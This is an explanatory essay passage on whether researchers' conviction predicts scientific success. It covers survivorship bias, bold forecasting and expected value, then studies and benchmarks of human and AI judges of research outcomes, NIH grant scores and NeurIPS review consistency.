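In the third row, conviction is quite informative. Believers are 2.25 times as likely to back a good direction as a bad one, so a direction with believers has a 20% chance of working, compared with 10% for all directions and 3% for those without believers. Even so, four out of five directions with believers fail. In the last row, every good direction has believers, but three quarters of the directions with believers still fail because there are four times as many of them as there are good directions. Strong belief can't be a reliable guide in a field where it is much more common than good ideas.

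The historian's interviews would sound the same in all four cases, even the first, where believers choose worse than chance. The number of winners would differ, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many good directions there were.

### Choosing the cases and choosing the trait

The historian interviewed every winner, but most success stories use only a few, as Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*. They add that two kinds of selection distort these stories. One is selection on the outcome, or survivorship bias. The other is selection of the trait, which means picking, from the many things true of any successful person, the one or two that make a satisfying explanation.

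Looking only at selected successes can make a feature seem to go with success when it actually goes with failure. In an illustration by Lifchits and colleagues, 4 of the 5 successes in a story share a feature, but only 6 of all 17 successes have it, and in the whole population it is associated with failure. They also give a real example from 2013, when the writer Malcolm Gladwell suggested that an extraordinary number of successful entrepreneurs are dyslexic. The evidence was one survey of entrepreneurs, to which 7% had replied.

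Both problems could apply to the celebrated AI bets. The winners shared conviction, but someone could also say they shared excellent students or a willingness to drop a method that wasn't working. With only three or so cases, almost any trait a biographer looks for will turn up in most of them.

It is sometimes possible to learn from successes alone. Bayes' theorem implies that

P(success | trait) = P(success) × P(trait | success) / P(trait)

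If 60% of winners had strong conviction but only 40% of everyone who tried did, researchers with strong conviction succeeded at 1.5 times the average rate. If the overall success rate was 10%, theirs was 15%. This calculation doesn't require examining any failures, but it does require a representative sample of winners, the overall success rate, and knowledge of how common conviction was among everyone who tried. Abraham Wald had similar information about the aircraft he studied.

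For research bets, the hardest of these numbers to find is probably the share of all contrarians who had strong conviction. A historian could estimate it with a case-control study, which Lifchits and colleagues mention as a sound way to study rare outcomes. The historian would collect all the successes and a small random sample of the failures, then correct for the sampling. Suppose 1,000 old grant proposals led to 20 successes, 15 of them by researchers with strong conviction. The historian samples 49 of the 980 failures, or one in 20, and finds that 20 were by researchers with strong conviction. Multiplying by 20 gives about 400 failures by researchers with strong conviction and 580 by the rest. The estimated success rate is then 15 in 415, or 3.6%, for researchers with strong conviction and 5 in 585, or 0.9%, for the rest.

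That would be a useful result, though some of the difference might come from persistence. The historian would also have to measure conviction from documents written at the time, since people who know how a project ended may misremember how sure they were.

### Why a correct bold call can be a bad sign

Choosing a direction that most experts reject is a bit like making a bold forecast, and there is better data on forecasts. Jerker Denrell, who had earlier questioned studies of successful founders, and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting a rare event can be a sign of poor judgement.

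Extreme outcomes are rare. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that managers who take all the available information into account therefore seldom predict one. Managers who overreact to a promising sign predict extreme outcomes much more often, so they also get more of them right. In an overview of his research, *top performance and strategic opportunities*, Denrell adds that correct predictions of successful new products will tend to come from intuitive methods, simply because those methods produce more extreme predictions.

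Denrell and Fang derive the result from a formal model of forecasting. An example with invented numbers shows how it can happen. Three people forecast how well 10,000 products will sell. Sales follow a bell curve, and 228 products are big hits, meaning that they sell more than two standard deviations above the average. Each person sees an early sign of each product's sales, blurred by random error:

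- The careful forecaster's signs contain as much noise as information, so this person halves each one to get the best estimate.
- The overreacting forecaster has equally noisy signs but takes them at face value.
- The well-informed forecaster has signs with only a quarter of the random error, and allows for it correctly.

| | Careful | Overreacting | Well informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error, in standard deviations | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
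| Big hits predicted | 23 | 786 | 196 |
| Correct predictions of a big hit | 14 | 145 | 161 |
| False alarms | 9 | 641 | 35 |

The overreacting forecaster is the least accurate of the three but correctly calls ten times as many big hits as the careful one. If all forecasters were one of these two types, in equal numbers, someone who had correctly called a big hit would have a 91% chance of being an overreactor.

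Some forecasters make bold calls because they are well informed. They and overreactors make similar numbers of correct bold calls, so an observer can hardly tell from one such call which kind of person made it. The observer would also need to know how common each kind is, or see the forecaster's false alarms. A correct bold call is therefore a bad sign only if overreactors outnumber people with exceptional information. That is plausible in most fields, but it is an assumption and could be wrong.

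Denrell and Fang tested their argument on professionals using a *Wall Street Journal* survey in which roughly 50 economists forecast figures such as inflation and unemployment every six months. According to the Freakonomics podcast, they examined seven consecutive surveys. The economists who had correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall.

In the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) reports that the analyst with the most correct extreme calls, six, had the worst overall record. This analyst's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, came closest in the last survey by predicting high inflation when most others expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans.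 He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous surveys.

The economists might have made bold forecasts to get attention, but the same pattern appeared in the two laboratory experiments. People who made wild predictions that came true were on average the worst predictors, although others remembered them for their successes. Denrell thinks personality explains the wild predictions in the laboratory, while television ratings and similar incentives encourage more of them elsewhere.

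A critic on the investment blog Daily Speculations was unimpressed by the study, whose data ran only from mid-2002 to mid-2005. The study counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction. Forecasters who correctly called a larger share of these outcomes also tended to have larger average errors, with a correlation of 0.53. The critic thought this was bound to happen, because anyone who often strays far from the average will usually be wrong.

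The complaint about the short period is fair, since one unusual episode could strongly affect three years of data. The other objection is that people who stray from the average will correctly predict more extremes and also make larger errors. That is true, but it is more or less what Denrell and Fang claim, so the objection is weaker. It would count against them only if they had also said that the bold forecasters lacked ability in some other way.

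Denrell goes further in the interview, saying that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all", and that even two in a row are more likely to be a fluke. This seems too strong as a general rule. Two correct calls would be good evidence of insight if the predictor had made only two, but not if they had made 50. Steven Levitt, an economist, told Freakonomics that his mother had been right about two stock market crashes in 15 years because she predicted one every year. He added that people whose wild predictions come true have every reason to remind others, while nobody gains much from bringing up the wrong ones.

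### When success after failure is a good sign

Twelve years later, Denrell co-wrote a paper that points the other way, *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022). They ask when someone who fails at first and then succeeds is more impressive than someone who succeeds twice. They focus on diagnosticity, which is how much an observer can learn from an outcome about the quality behind it. A success is more diagnostic the larger the ratio of strong candidates' success rate to weak candidates' success rate. For example, if there are equal numbers of strong and weak candidates, and 50% of the strong ones and 5% of the weak ones succeed, about 91% of the successful candidates are strong.

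An early success often brings money, attention and good colleagues, and an early failure takes them away. This changes how hard the next task is, and so how much a second success reveals. In the two-period model, half the candidates are strong and half are weak:

- In the first period, 60% of strong candidates and 40% of weak ones succeed.
- After a success, 70% of strong candidates and 59.5% of weak ones succeed again.
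- After a failure, 50% of strong candidates succeed but only 5% of weak ones do.

With 1,000 strong and 1,000 weak candidates, the results are:

| First and second result | Strong | Weak | Chance that the candidate is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 420 | 238 | 64% |
| Success, failure | 180 | 162 | 53% |
| Failure, success | 200 | 30 | 87% |
| Failure, failure | 200 | 570 | 26% |

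People who succeed after a failure are more likely to be strong candidates than people who never failed. An early success makes weak candidates almost as likely as strong ones to succeed again, so a second success adds little information about who is strong. After a failure, strong candidates are ten times as likely to succeed as weak ones, so a success then is very informative.

The result is sensitive to that 5%. If 20% of weak candidates recovered from a failure, the chance that a recovered candidate is strong would fall from 87% to 62.5%, slightly below the figure for two successes. If 30% recovered, it would be 53%.

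Adversity can also hurt everyone about equally. In another example by Denrell and colleagues, strong candidates succeed 70% of the time at first and weak ones 30%, but after a failure the rates drop to 15% and 10%. Someone who fails and then succeeds has only a 39% chance of being strong, compared with 82% for someone who succeeds twice. In general, a recovery is impressive when ability can make up for a lack of resources. When success requires both ability and resources, almost everybody without resources fails, and the few exceptions are mostly lucky.

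The same reasoning suggests that failure despite plenty of resources can be especially informative. In a third example, only strong candidates gain much from an early success. A candidate who succeeds and then fails is strong 23% of the time, compared with 37% for one who fails twice. This may apply to famous researchers whose later projects get every advantage and still fail.

Denrell and colleagues found some support for the model among Canadian players in the National Hockey League. Most had played in Canada's junior league, which gives young players experience and coaching, but 7.5% had not. They earned about 11% more than the others and scored more points. However, the data covers only people who reached the top league, so it can't show how many equally good players never got there. Early rejection may also have made some of the players who missed the junior league work harder.

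An experiment with music avoids the second problem, because songs can't try harder. Visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs and download them. Some visitors chose without seeing what others had downloaded, and their choices gave a measure of each song's quality. The rest were split into eight separate groups of about 700 and saw the songs in order of popularity within their group. Among songs that ended with the same share of downloads, those that had been less popular with the first 30 visitors were of higher quality on average. But the effect was fairly small, and the best songs generally finished at the top. Denrell and colleagues also note that successful underdogs are rare, so preferring people with more successes is seldom wrong.

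### A researcher vindicated after decades

Suppose a researcher spends 25 years on an idea that most of the field rejects, and it then becomes the standard approach. In Denrell and Fang's model, the researcher made one extreme prediction that came true, so an observer should suspect overreaction. In the underdog model, the researcher succeeded without the money and students that others had, which suggests exceptional ability.

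The two models can share one calculation. Suppose overreactors are nine times as common as well-informed people and, as with the product forecasts, the two kinds are about equally likely to make any given correct call. Before taking the hard years into account, a vindicated researcher has a 10% chance of being well informed. What the hard years add depends on who got through them:

- If half of the well-informed people but only a tenth of the overreactors kept going, the chance rises to 36%.
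- If the same share of both groups kept going, it stays at 10%.
- If a quarter of the well-informed people and half of the overreactors kept going, it falls to 5%.

Adversity might filter for stubbornness more than for judgement. A hockey player without talent can't last long in the sport, but a researcher can often keep pursuing a wrong idea, especially if no decisive test is available. Someone who overreacts to promising signs will keep finding reasons to continue, while a more careful colleague may sensibly move to something else.

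The models also concern different abilities. Denrell and Fang's is about how well people predict what will succeed. The underdog model is about the ability to make something succeed, which might consist of technical skill, good management or hard work. A researcher could be very good at this and still be no better than others at choosing directions. Their success after decades in a small laboratory would then be an excellent reason to hire them, but a weaker reason to follow their advice about what to work on next.

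An observer would learn most from a dated list of all the researcher's bold predictions, including those that failed. One success suggests insight if the researcher made two serious bets, but not if they made 30. It would also help to know how other believers in the idea did once circumstances improved. If many groups quickly got it to work when cheap computers arrived, the change helped everyone still working on it, and the success is little evidence of any one researcher's judgement. If only the most capable groups managed it, the underdog model fits better.

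The researcher's original reasons matter too. Someone who wrote beforehand that the idea would start working once computers were a thousand times faster made a much more detailed prediction than someone who just expected it to work somehow. A person who overreacts to evidence is unlikely to get several such details right by luck. The believers in neural networks have a mixed record on this test, because many of them realised only late how much larger their networks had to be.

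### Low hit rates and unequal payoffs

One objection is that average accuracy may be the wrong standard. Freakonomics compares bold forecasters to home-run hitters, who miss a lot but win games. When the interviewer put a similar point to Denrell, he agreed that one hit can bring huge gains, but said that anyone who relies heavily on the person who had it probably won't benefit overall. His data can't really settle this, because average error gives about the same weight to a miss in an ordinary year as to a miss in a crisis.

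The product forecasters show how much payoffs can matter. Suppose an investor gains 100 for backing a big hit and loses 1 for backing any other product. Following the careful forecaster's 23 predictions would earn the investor 1,391. Following the overreacting forecaster's 786 predictions would earn 14,500 − 641 = 13,859, about ten times as much, even though more than four in five of those predictions are wrong.

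However, the careful forecaster can do better still by backing every product with more than about a 1% chance of being a big hit, since these payoffs make any such product worth backing. That would mean backing 3,093 products, catching 215 of the 228 big hits and earning 21,500 − 2,878 = 18,622. The forecaster would be backing nearly a third of the products while expecting over 90% of those to disappoint. So unequal payoffs are a good reason to back long shots, but not to be convinced that any particular one will work.

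A researcher can't make thousands of bets, but the same arithmetic applies to one. Suppose a safe direction has a 50% chance of producing something worth 4, and a long shot has a 5% chance of producing something worth 100:

- the safe direction has an expected value of 0.5 × 4 = 2
- the long shot has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 = 5

The long shot is the better choice for maximising expected value, but 95 out of 100 researchers who take such a bet will fail. The 95 who fail judged as well as the five who succeed. Even a researcher who could make ten such bets would have a 60% chance of never succeeding.

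This defence is easy to abuse, since the backer of a hopeless idea can always claim that success would be worth more. If the long shot's chance is really 1%, its expected value is only 1, and the safe direction is better. Failures are weak evidence of this mistake, because a 1% bet fails 99% of the time and a 5% bet fails 95% of the time.

A success is stronger evidence about a researcher's judgement than a failure. Suppose equally many researchers make bets with a 5% chance of success and bets with a 1% chance. If each makes only one bet, a winner is five times as likely to have made a 5% bet. This result differs from Denrell and Fang's because their overreactors succeed by making more bold predictions, whereas here everyone makes the same number of bets. If the researchers who make 1% bets each try five, while the others still make one, a winner is about equally likely to come from either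 group. We can therefore infer rather little about someone's judgement from a single celebrated success unless we know how many earlier attempts they made, and most accounts of famous researchers leave that number out.

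## Experiments on success stories and on predicting research results

People who hear research success stories might discount them, since most people can see that a few hand-picked successes prove little. Lifchits and colleagues tested whether people discount success stories, using startups rather than research. They showed people a handful of successful founders, warned them that the examples were one-sided, and asked them to bet on a new founder.

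### Betting after a success story

The 1,650 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace Fei-Fei Li had used to label ImageNet. Each of them chose between two unnamed founders, a college graduate and a college dropout, and won $1 if the chosen founder had started a "unicorn", a startup worth over $1 billion. Before the bet, chance put each person in one of three groups:

- one group saw five unicorns, each with the name of a founder who had graduated
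- another saw the same five companies, each with the name of a founder who had dropped out
- the third saw no examples

The same companies could serve both groups because each had founders of both kinds. Spotify, for example, had one graduate and one dropout.

Above the examples, participants read that not everyone believed graduates (or dropouts) did better, and that many unicorns had the other kind of founder. They then had to answer questions to show that they understood the bias in the examples, and to confirm that the two founders in the bet would come from a representative database that left out the companies they had just seen. Lifchits and colleagues excluded everyone who failed any of these checks. The 1,317 people who remained should therefore have ignored the examples.

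| Examples shown | Bet on the graduate | At least "fairly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 87% | 85% |
| None | 47% | 74% |
| Dropouts | 32% | 78% |

The choice of examples moved the bets by 55 percentage points, and most people were fairly sure of the answer their examples favoured. Many also made up a causal explanation, although the experiment had offered none. Some thought that a graduate would know more about running a business, others that a dropout might be a creative visionary. Among people who had seen graduates, 85% of the explanations favoured graduates, compared with 38% among people who had seen dropouts. The group without examples gave causal explanations most often. So people seem to invent reasons readily with or without examples, and the examples mainly affected which side the reasons supported.

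There are some reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. Unicorns are so rare that each bet had only a 1 in 500 chance of paying out and was worth a fifth of a cent on average, so participants had little reason to think hard. They also had to pick one founder or the other, and a small influence can flip the choice of someone with no firm view. But the confidence ratings suggest that the influence wasn't small. On a scale from −100 (certain of the dropout) to 100 (certain of the graduate), the average was −21 after participants saw dropouts and 45 after they saw graduates.

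The implications for trained researchers are less clear. An AI researcher who hears about Geoffrey Hinton also knows of projects that failed, has technical evidence to consider and has far more at stake than a dollar. These differences should weaken the effect, but the experiment can't show by how much. On the other hand, real success stories are much more vivid than a table of five names and seldom come with a warning. A brief warning probably won't undo the effect of a good story anyway, since people who had acknowledged the bias in detail were still swayed by it minutes later.

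### Picking the better of two methods

Researchers might be swayed by stories about taste and still be good at judging actual ideas. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using pairs of methods already compared in a published paper, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. Judges read a description of each method without the results, then predicted which had done better on more of the paper's benchmarks, or standard tests.

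The human judges were 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, with five assigned to each of five topics. About two-thirds had published on their topic. They typically spent nine minutes on a pair. The majority vote of the five was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance.

A sample of 45 leaves a lot of uncertainty. The standard error is

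√(0.489 × 0.511 / 45) = 0.075

so the 95% range runs from about 34% to 64%. The panels could have been worse than chance or moderately good, but they were probably not very reliable. If each expert had been right 60% of the time and had voted independently, the majority would have been right 68% of the time, just above this range. Experts in the same field tend to share mistakes, however, so individual accuracy of 60% remains possible.

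The experts didn't agree with each other much either. An average expert sided with the panel's majority 75% of the time. Five people flipping coins would side with their majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it.

Wen and colleagues also report a score of 60% for the best experts. They picked the top scorer on each topic and combined those five people's answers on the same pairs. This inflates the figure, because the highest of five scores is partly luck. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five coin-flippers would average 69%. Shared opinions among the experts would lower that number, but 60% is still no sign that any of them had real skill. It would have been fairer to pick the best people on one set of pairs and test them on another. Jaffe and Sherburn make a similar selection in their benchmark of experimental taste, where the human baseline on each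 task is the best of the attempts by at least two experts, which makes the comparison harder for the AI systems.

Mathematical complexity seems to have misled the experts. They often picked the more mathematically complex method in pairs where it had lost, perhaps because they took difficult mathematics as a sign of serious work. But these pairs were chosen because the more complex method lost, so even someone who gave complexity exactly the right weight would do badly on them. A fair test would also need the pairs where the more complex method won.

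### What a trained model could predict

Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search papers from before June 2024. The model was right on 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs and 77% of the full test set of 1,585. It beat the panels by only seven of the 45 pairs, which is about one and a half standard errors if the model's mistakes and the panels' were unrelated, so the evidence that it beats experts is fairly weak. The much larger full test set provides very strong evidence that it beats chance.

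Before this training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. The whole improvement came from training it on the outcomes alone. When it was also trained on its own written reasoning, it scored 48%. This fits Neel Nanda's view that people learn taste from many varied examples, but a person can't get examples nearly this fast. A researcher who gets feedback three times a year would need 2,000 years to see 6,000 examples.

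The trained system also answered 63.6% of 33 comparisons involving new, unpublished ideas correctly. This is a better test of foresight, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 47% to 80%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model. The researchers collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks and trained a model with 8 billion parameters. It picked the better-performing idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. The trained model was right on 71% of pairs with a small gap in performance and 86% of pairs with a gap about twice as large.

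This is weaker evidence of foresight than it appears. The test methods came from the same years as the training methods, so the model could have learned which techniques were performing well at the time. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored only 46%, the same as GPT-5. A model guessing afresh each time would score 25%, because an answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places. Even so, much of the skill clearly didn't carry over to these fields. One version reached 67.5% on the test set from Wen and colleagues, but its written reasons were often poor, and it sometimes preferred an idea for being "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates. Mule and colleagues did not compare the model with human experts.

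### After a hundred hours of work

The pairs in these tests came mostly from published work, so they leave out many ideas that failed completely. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) avoided this problem by having people carry out ideas whose results nobody knew yet. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea for improving language models through better prompts. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent had written 24. Each researcher spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know whether a human or the AI had written each idea scored the papers, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with earlier ratings of the ideas alone.

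| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas higher before anyone had tried them, but that lead disappeared once people had carried them out. The human ideas finished slightly ahead, though with 43 projects this could be chance. The more important result for research taste is that scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases. Among the AI ideas, those that had most excited reviewers tended to become the less exciting papers.

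The reviewers' comments suggest that the correlation was weak partly because reviewers often assumed a bare idea would work. Once they had results, they noticed weak comparisons, heavy computing requirements and small gains over simpler methods. Noise probably weakened the correlation too, since only four or five people reviewed each paper. Si and colleagues also barred researchers from changing the core method, whereas someone working on their own idea would normally adapt it after a setback.

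Random assignment also separates the merit of an idea from the enthusiasm of the person working on it, because these researchers kept working on ideas they had not chosen. The study had no second group working on ideas they believed in, so it could not measure how much conviction adds.

### Judging proposals for safety research

Several benchmarks, such as *rTaste* (2026), test how well AI agents judge early-stage research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) introduced the first one for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 project proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

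Baig and colleagues measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, who had not been part of the same discussion. Initial preferences matched 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, but that figure comes from only 65 comparisons and could easily be off by 11 points or more. Discussion didn't help by itself, since agreement across all revised preferences was 49%.

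Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. Running the project might settle a disagreement about the facts, but not one about how much novelty matters.

The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was very confident in their preference and saw a large difference in quality. Other researchers would agree with that preference an estimated 77% of the time, and the best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a high score means only that a judge shares the researchers' preferences. The findings of Si and colleagues suggest that those preferences might be poor predictors of how the projects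 would turn out.

An informal trial supports the same conclusion. In December 2025 the team generated 40 proposals with an AI system, chose the two it considered best, and entered them in a real selection round without saying where they came from. Of 74 proposals, one came 37th and the other last.

*Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, instead uses published papers as the standard. It describes a test in which seven AI models saw only the main finding of each of four safety papers and had to guess the follow-up experiments, with up to 64 guesses at a time. Between them, the models guessed all eight hidden experiments for one paper but only two of seven for another. The five they missed all concerned inoculation prompting, a connection no model made. Inoculation prompting means asking a model for bad behaviour during training so that it doesn't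 pick up the behaviour more generally.

A commenter pointed out mistakes in the check for whether models had memorised the papers, but was more worried about the small number of papers. The test also rewards guessing what the authors did, so a brilliant experiment that they never considered would score nothing. Some of the models' suggestions that didn't match the papers look sensible.

### How far this resembles choosing a direction

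Choosing between two methods on a benchmark differs from choosing what to work on for ten years, because the benchmark's goal is fixed, both methods already exist, and the answer depends on today's computers and data. In 1998, a good judge would have correctly picked support vector machines over neural networks on many benchmarks, but might then have given a student bad advice about what to work on for the next twenty years.

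The benchmark task may also be harder because methods from the same paper are often similar, and Mule and colleagues found that large differences are easier to predict than small ones. Experts had nine minutes per pair, while a researcher can spend months reading and running small experiments before committing to a direction. So the panels' poor results are a good reason to distrust quick impressions of a new method, but only weak evidence about strategic taste.

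Training on past outcomes can't easily close this gap. The models learned from thousands of comparisons with known outcomes, and no such record exists for ten-year bets. A model trained only on the famous cases would probably learn to favour stubbornness.

### Whether confidence tracked accuracy

Testing whether conviction is informative requires recording how sure people are and then checking whether they were right. Wen and colleagues asked their experts for a choice and a reason, but report no confidence ratings. Baig and colleagues recorded confidence, but could compare it only with other researchers' opinions. Agreement was higher when confidence was strong, which might mean that confident researchers see real differences in quality or that they share the same assumptions.

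*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) turned recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology into 405 questions and asked experts in the relevant subfields to predict the results. The experts also rated their confidence and how predictable each result was without running the experiment. They were right only about 20% of the time across multiple-choice, numerical and written answers. But their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they considered least predictable to about 80% on the most predictable, and it also rose with their confidence. The AI models scored between 14% and 26% overall, and their confidence was almost useless for judging whether a prediction was correct.

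This is the best evidence here that experts' confidence can track their accuracy. But it covers a small share of cases, because with an overall accuracy of 20%, the answers in the 80% group can't have been more than about a fifth of all answers. Those results also followed from established principles, which a contrarian bet lacks. And the experts had no personal stake in the experiments. Someone who can tell which of a stranger's results are predictable may still be far too sure of a programme they have worked on for years.

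Wen and colleagues could have run a similar test for AI research by asking each expert for a probability as well as a choice. With their 222 usable answers, the difference in accuracy between the more confident half and the less confident half would have had a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so they could have detected a gap of 15 points but probably not one of 5.

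## Studies of whether early judgements predict scientific success

Research funders score thousands of proposals before the work begins, conferences score papers before anyone has cited them, and databases hold the complete output of people with one famous success. These records let researchers compare early judgements with later results across many projects, including disappointing ones. But nearly all such comparisons measure success by citations, so they undervalue contrarian bets that the field hasn't yet accepted.

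### Grant scores at the US National Institutes of Health

The largest of these records comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's biggest funder of medical research. A panel of scientists scores each application, and the NIH converts the score to a percentile rank among the applications that panel has reviewed. Zero is the best percentile, and the NIH funds applications roughly in order until the money runs out. In a 2015 study, Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and related patents.

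A score ten points worse, about one standard deviation, was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers, after controlling for the applicant's earlier publications, grants, experience and institution. The panels therefore weren't just rewarding famous names. The gap was wider for the most successful papers. Grants with the worse score produced 22% fewer papers that ranked in the most-cited 0.1% of their year.

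Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same data and reached a much gloomier conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a score of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If someone picked one grant at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score only 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

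The two analyses are compatible. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, each extra point in a grant's score was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, so a gap of ten points was worth about 96, or about a third of the average of 291 across all the grants Li and Agha studied. But individual grants typically missed the number predicted from their score by about 600 citations, mostly because a few grants did extremely well. The scores are therefore useful to an agency that funds thousands of projects, but they are little help in predicting how one particular project will turn out.

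### What funded work leaves out

Part of the relation between scores and results disappears when researchers study only funded projects, because those projects all have similar scores. Suppose that scores and results both follow bell curves, with a correlation r of 0.5 across all applications, and that an agency funds the best-scoring fifth. The scores of the funded projects have only 0.47 times the original spread. Calling this ratio u, the correlation among funded projects is

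ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²) = 0.5 × 0.47 / √(1 − 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.22) = 0.26

Scores now explain 7% of the variation in results instead of 25%, although the reviewers are as good as before. Reversing the calculation, the correlation of 0.09 that Fang and colleagues found would correspond to about 0.19 across all applications. This estimate is rough because citations are far from normally distributed, but it suggests that the relation would still be modest if the missing applications were included.

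Adding the rejected applications wouldn't solve the problem, because applicants who get no money may never do the work, which is why Li and Agha left them out. Their data also contain a small example of how selection can mislead. About 1% of the funded grants had scores worse than 50, and officials had usually made an exception to fund them. Among these grants, worse scores went with more citations. A project funded despite such a poor score probably has something else in its favour, so we can't infer much from these few exceptions about the many applications with similar scores that the NIH turned down.

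Samples of funded proposals probably include few contrarian ones. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that agencies typically use the simple average of reviewers' scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. For example, a proposal that gets 10, 10 and 4 from three reviewers averages 8, and ranks below one that gets 8.5 from all three. The NIH results may therefore be a poor guide to how well experts judge ideas that most of their field dislikes.

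### Reviewers at a machine learning conference

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the programme chairs of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, one committee accepted 43 and the other 44, but both committees accepted only 22 of the same papers, so a different committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Committees choosing at random would have agreed on about a quarter of the papers they accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that a repeat of the experiment in 2021, when the conference was much larger, had about the same result.

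In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) compared the 2014 papers' review scores with their later citations, since disagreement among reviewers doesn't prove that they were wrong. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which could easily be chance. Among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they traced, it was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at telling which of the good ones would matter.

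This conclusion may be slightly harsh on the reviewers, because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which weakens the correlation for the same reason as with grants. Cortes and Lawrence also couldn't find almost half of the rejected papers, many of which may have had little impact. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Using it alone as evidence of reviewers' poor judgement would be misleading, because it was the most successful of the 680 rejected papers they could find.

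Reviewers had also rated how confident they were in each review. For accepted papers, their confidence predicted citations better than the quality score did, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt surer about clearly written papers, and that clear papers get more citations. If so, the reviewers' confidence reflected the clarity of the writing rather than the importance of the idea.

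### How well researchers judge their own work

Authors know their papers better than reviewers do, but they also have more reason to believe in them. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2021 how likely each paper was to be accepted. They told respondents that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions in recent years. The conference accepted 25.8% that year, but the median of the 9,907 answers was 70%, and more than one answer in twenty was 100%.

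Authors' estimates of their chance of acceptance matched the real acceptance rates quite well up to 35%. Above that, authors who gave higher estimates were no more likely to succeed, even when they said 90% rather than 50%. More than 85% of the estimates were 40% or higher, so for most papers, how confident the author was did not help predict the result.

The overconfidence was costly on a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, so lower is better. If a quarter of papers get in, someone who says 25% every time scores

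0.25 × (1 − 0.25)² + 0.75 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.19

The most senior authors, whom the conference had invited to oversee other reviewers, averaged 0.33. They would have done much better by giving the usual acceptance rate for every paper.

The same authors were better at comparing their own papers with one another. When an author had ranked one paper above another for scientific contribution and only one was accepted, it was the higher-ranked paper 66% of the time. General optimism raises an author's opinion of both papers, so it cancels out in a comparison. But co-authors who ranked the same two papers disagreed 32% of the time.

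Only about a quarter of those surveyed replied, and some may have exaggerated in case reviewers saw their answers. Acceptance is also a poor test of merit when a different committee would replace half of the accepted papers. That randomness would weaken any link between confidence and success, but it can't explain why authors overestimated their chances of acceptance so much.

*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) used citations instead. In early 2023, the researchers asked authors who had submitted several papers to ICML, another leading machine learning conference, to rank those papers. They then counted citations over the 16 months from July 2023. The table compares citations for each author's top and bottom papers, first by the author's own ranking and then by the reviewers' final scores.

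| Average citations | Author's top choice | Author's bottom choice | Reviewers' top choice | Reviewers' bottom choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
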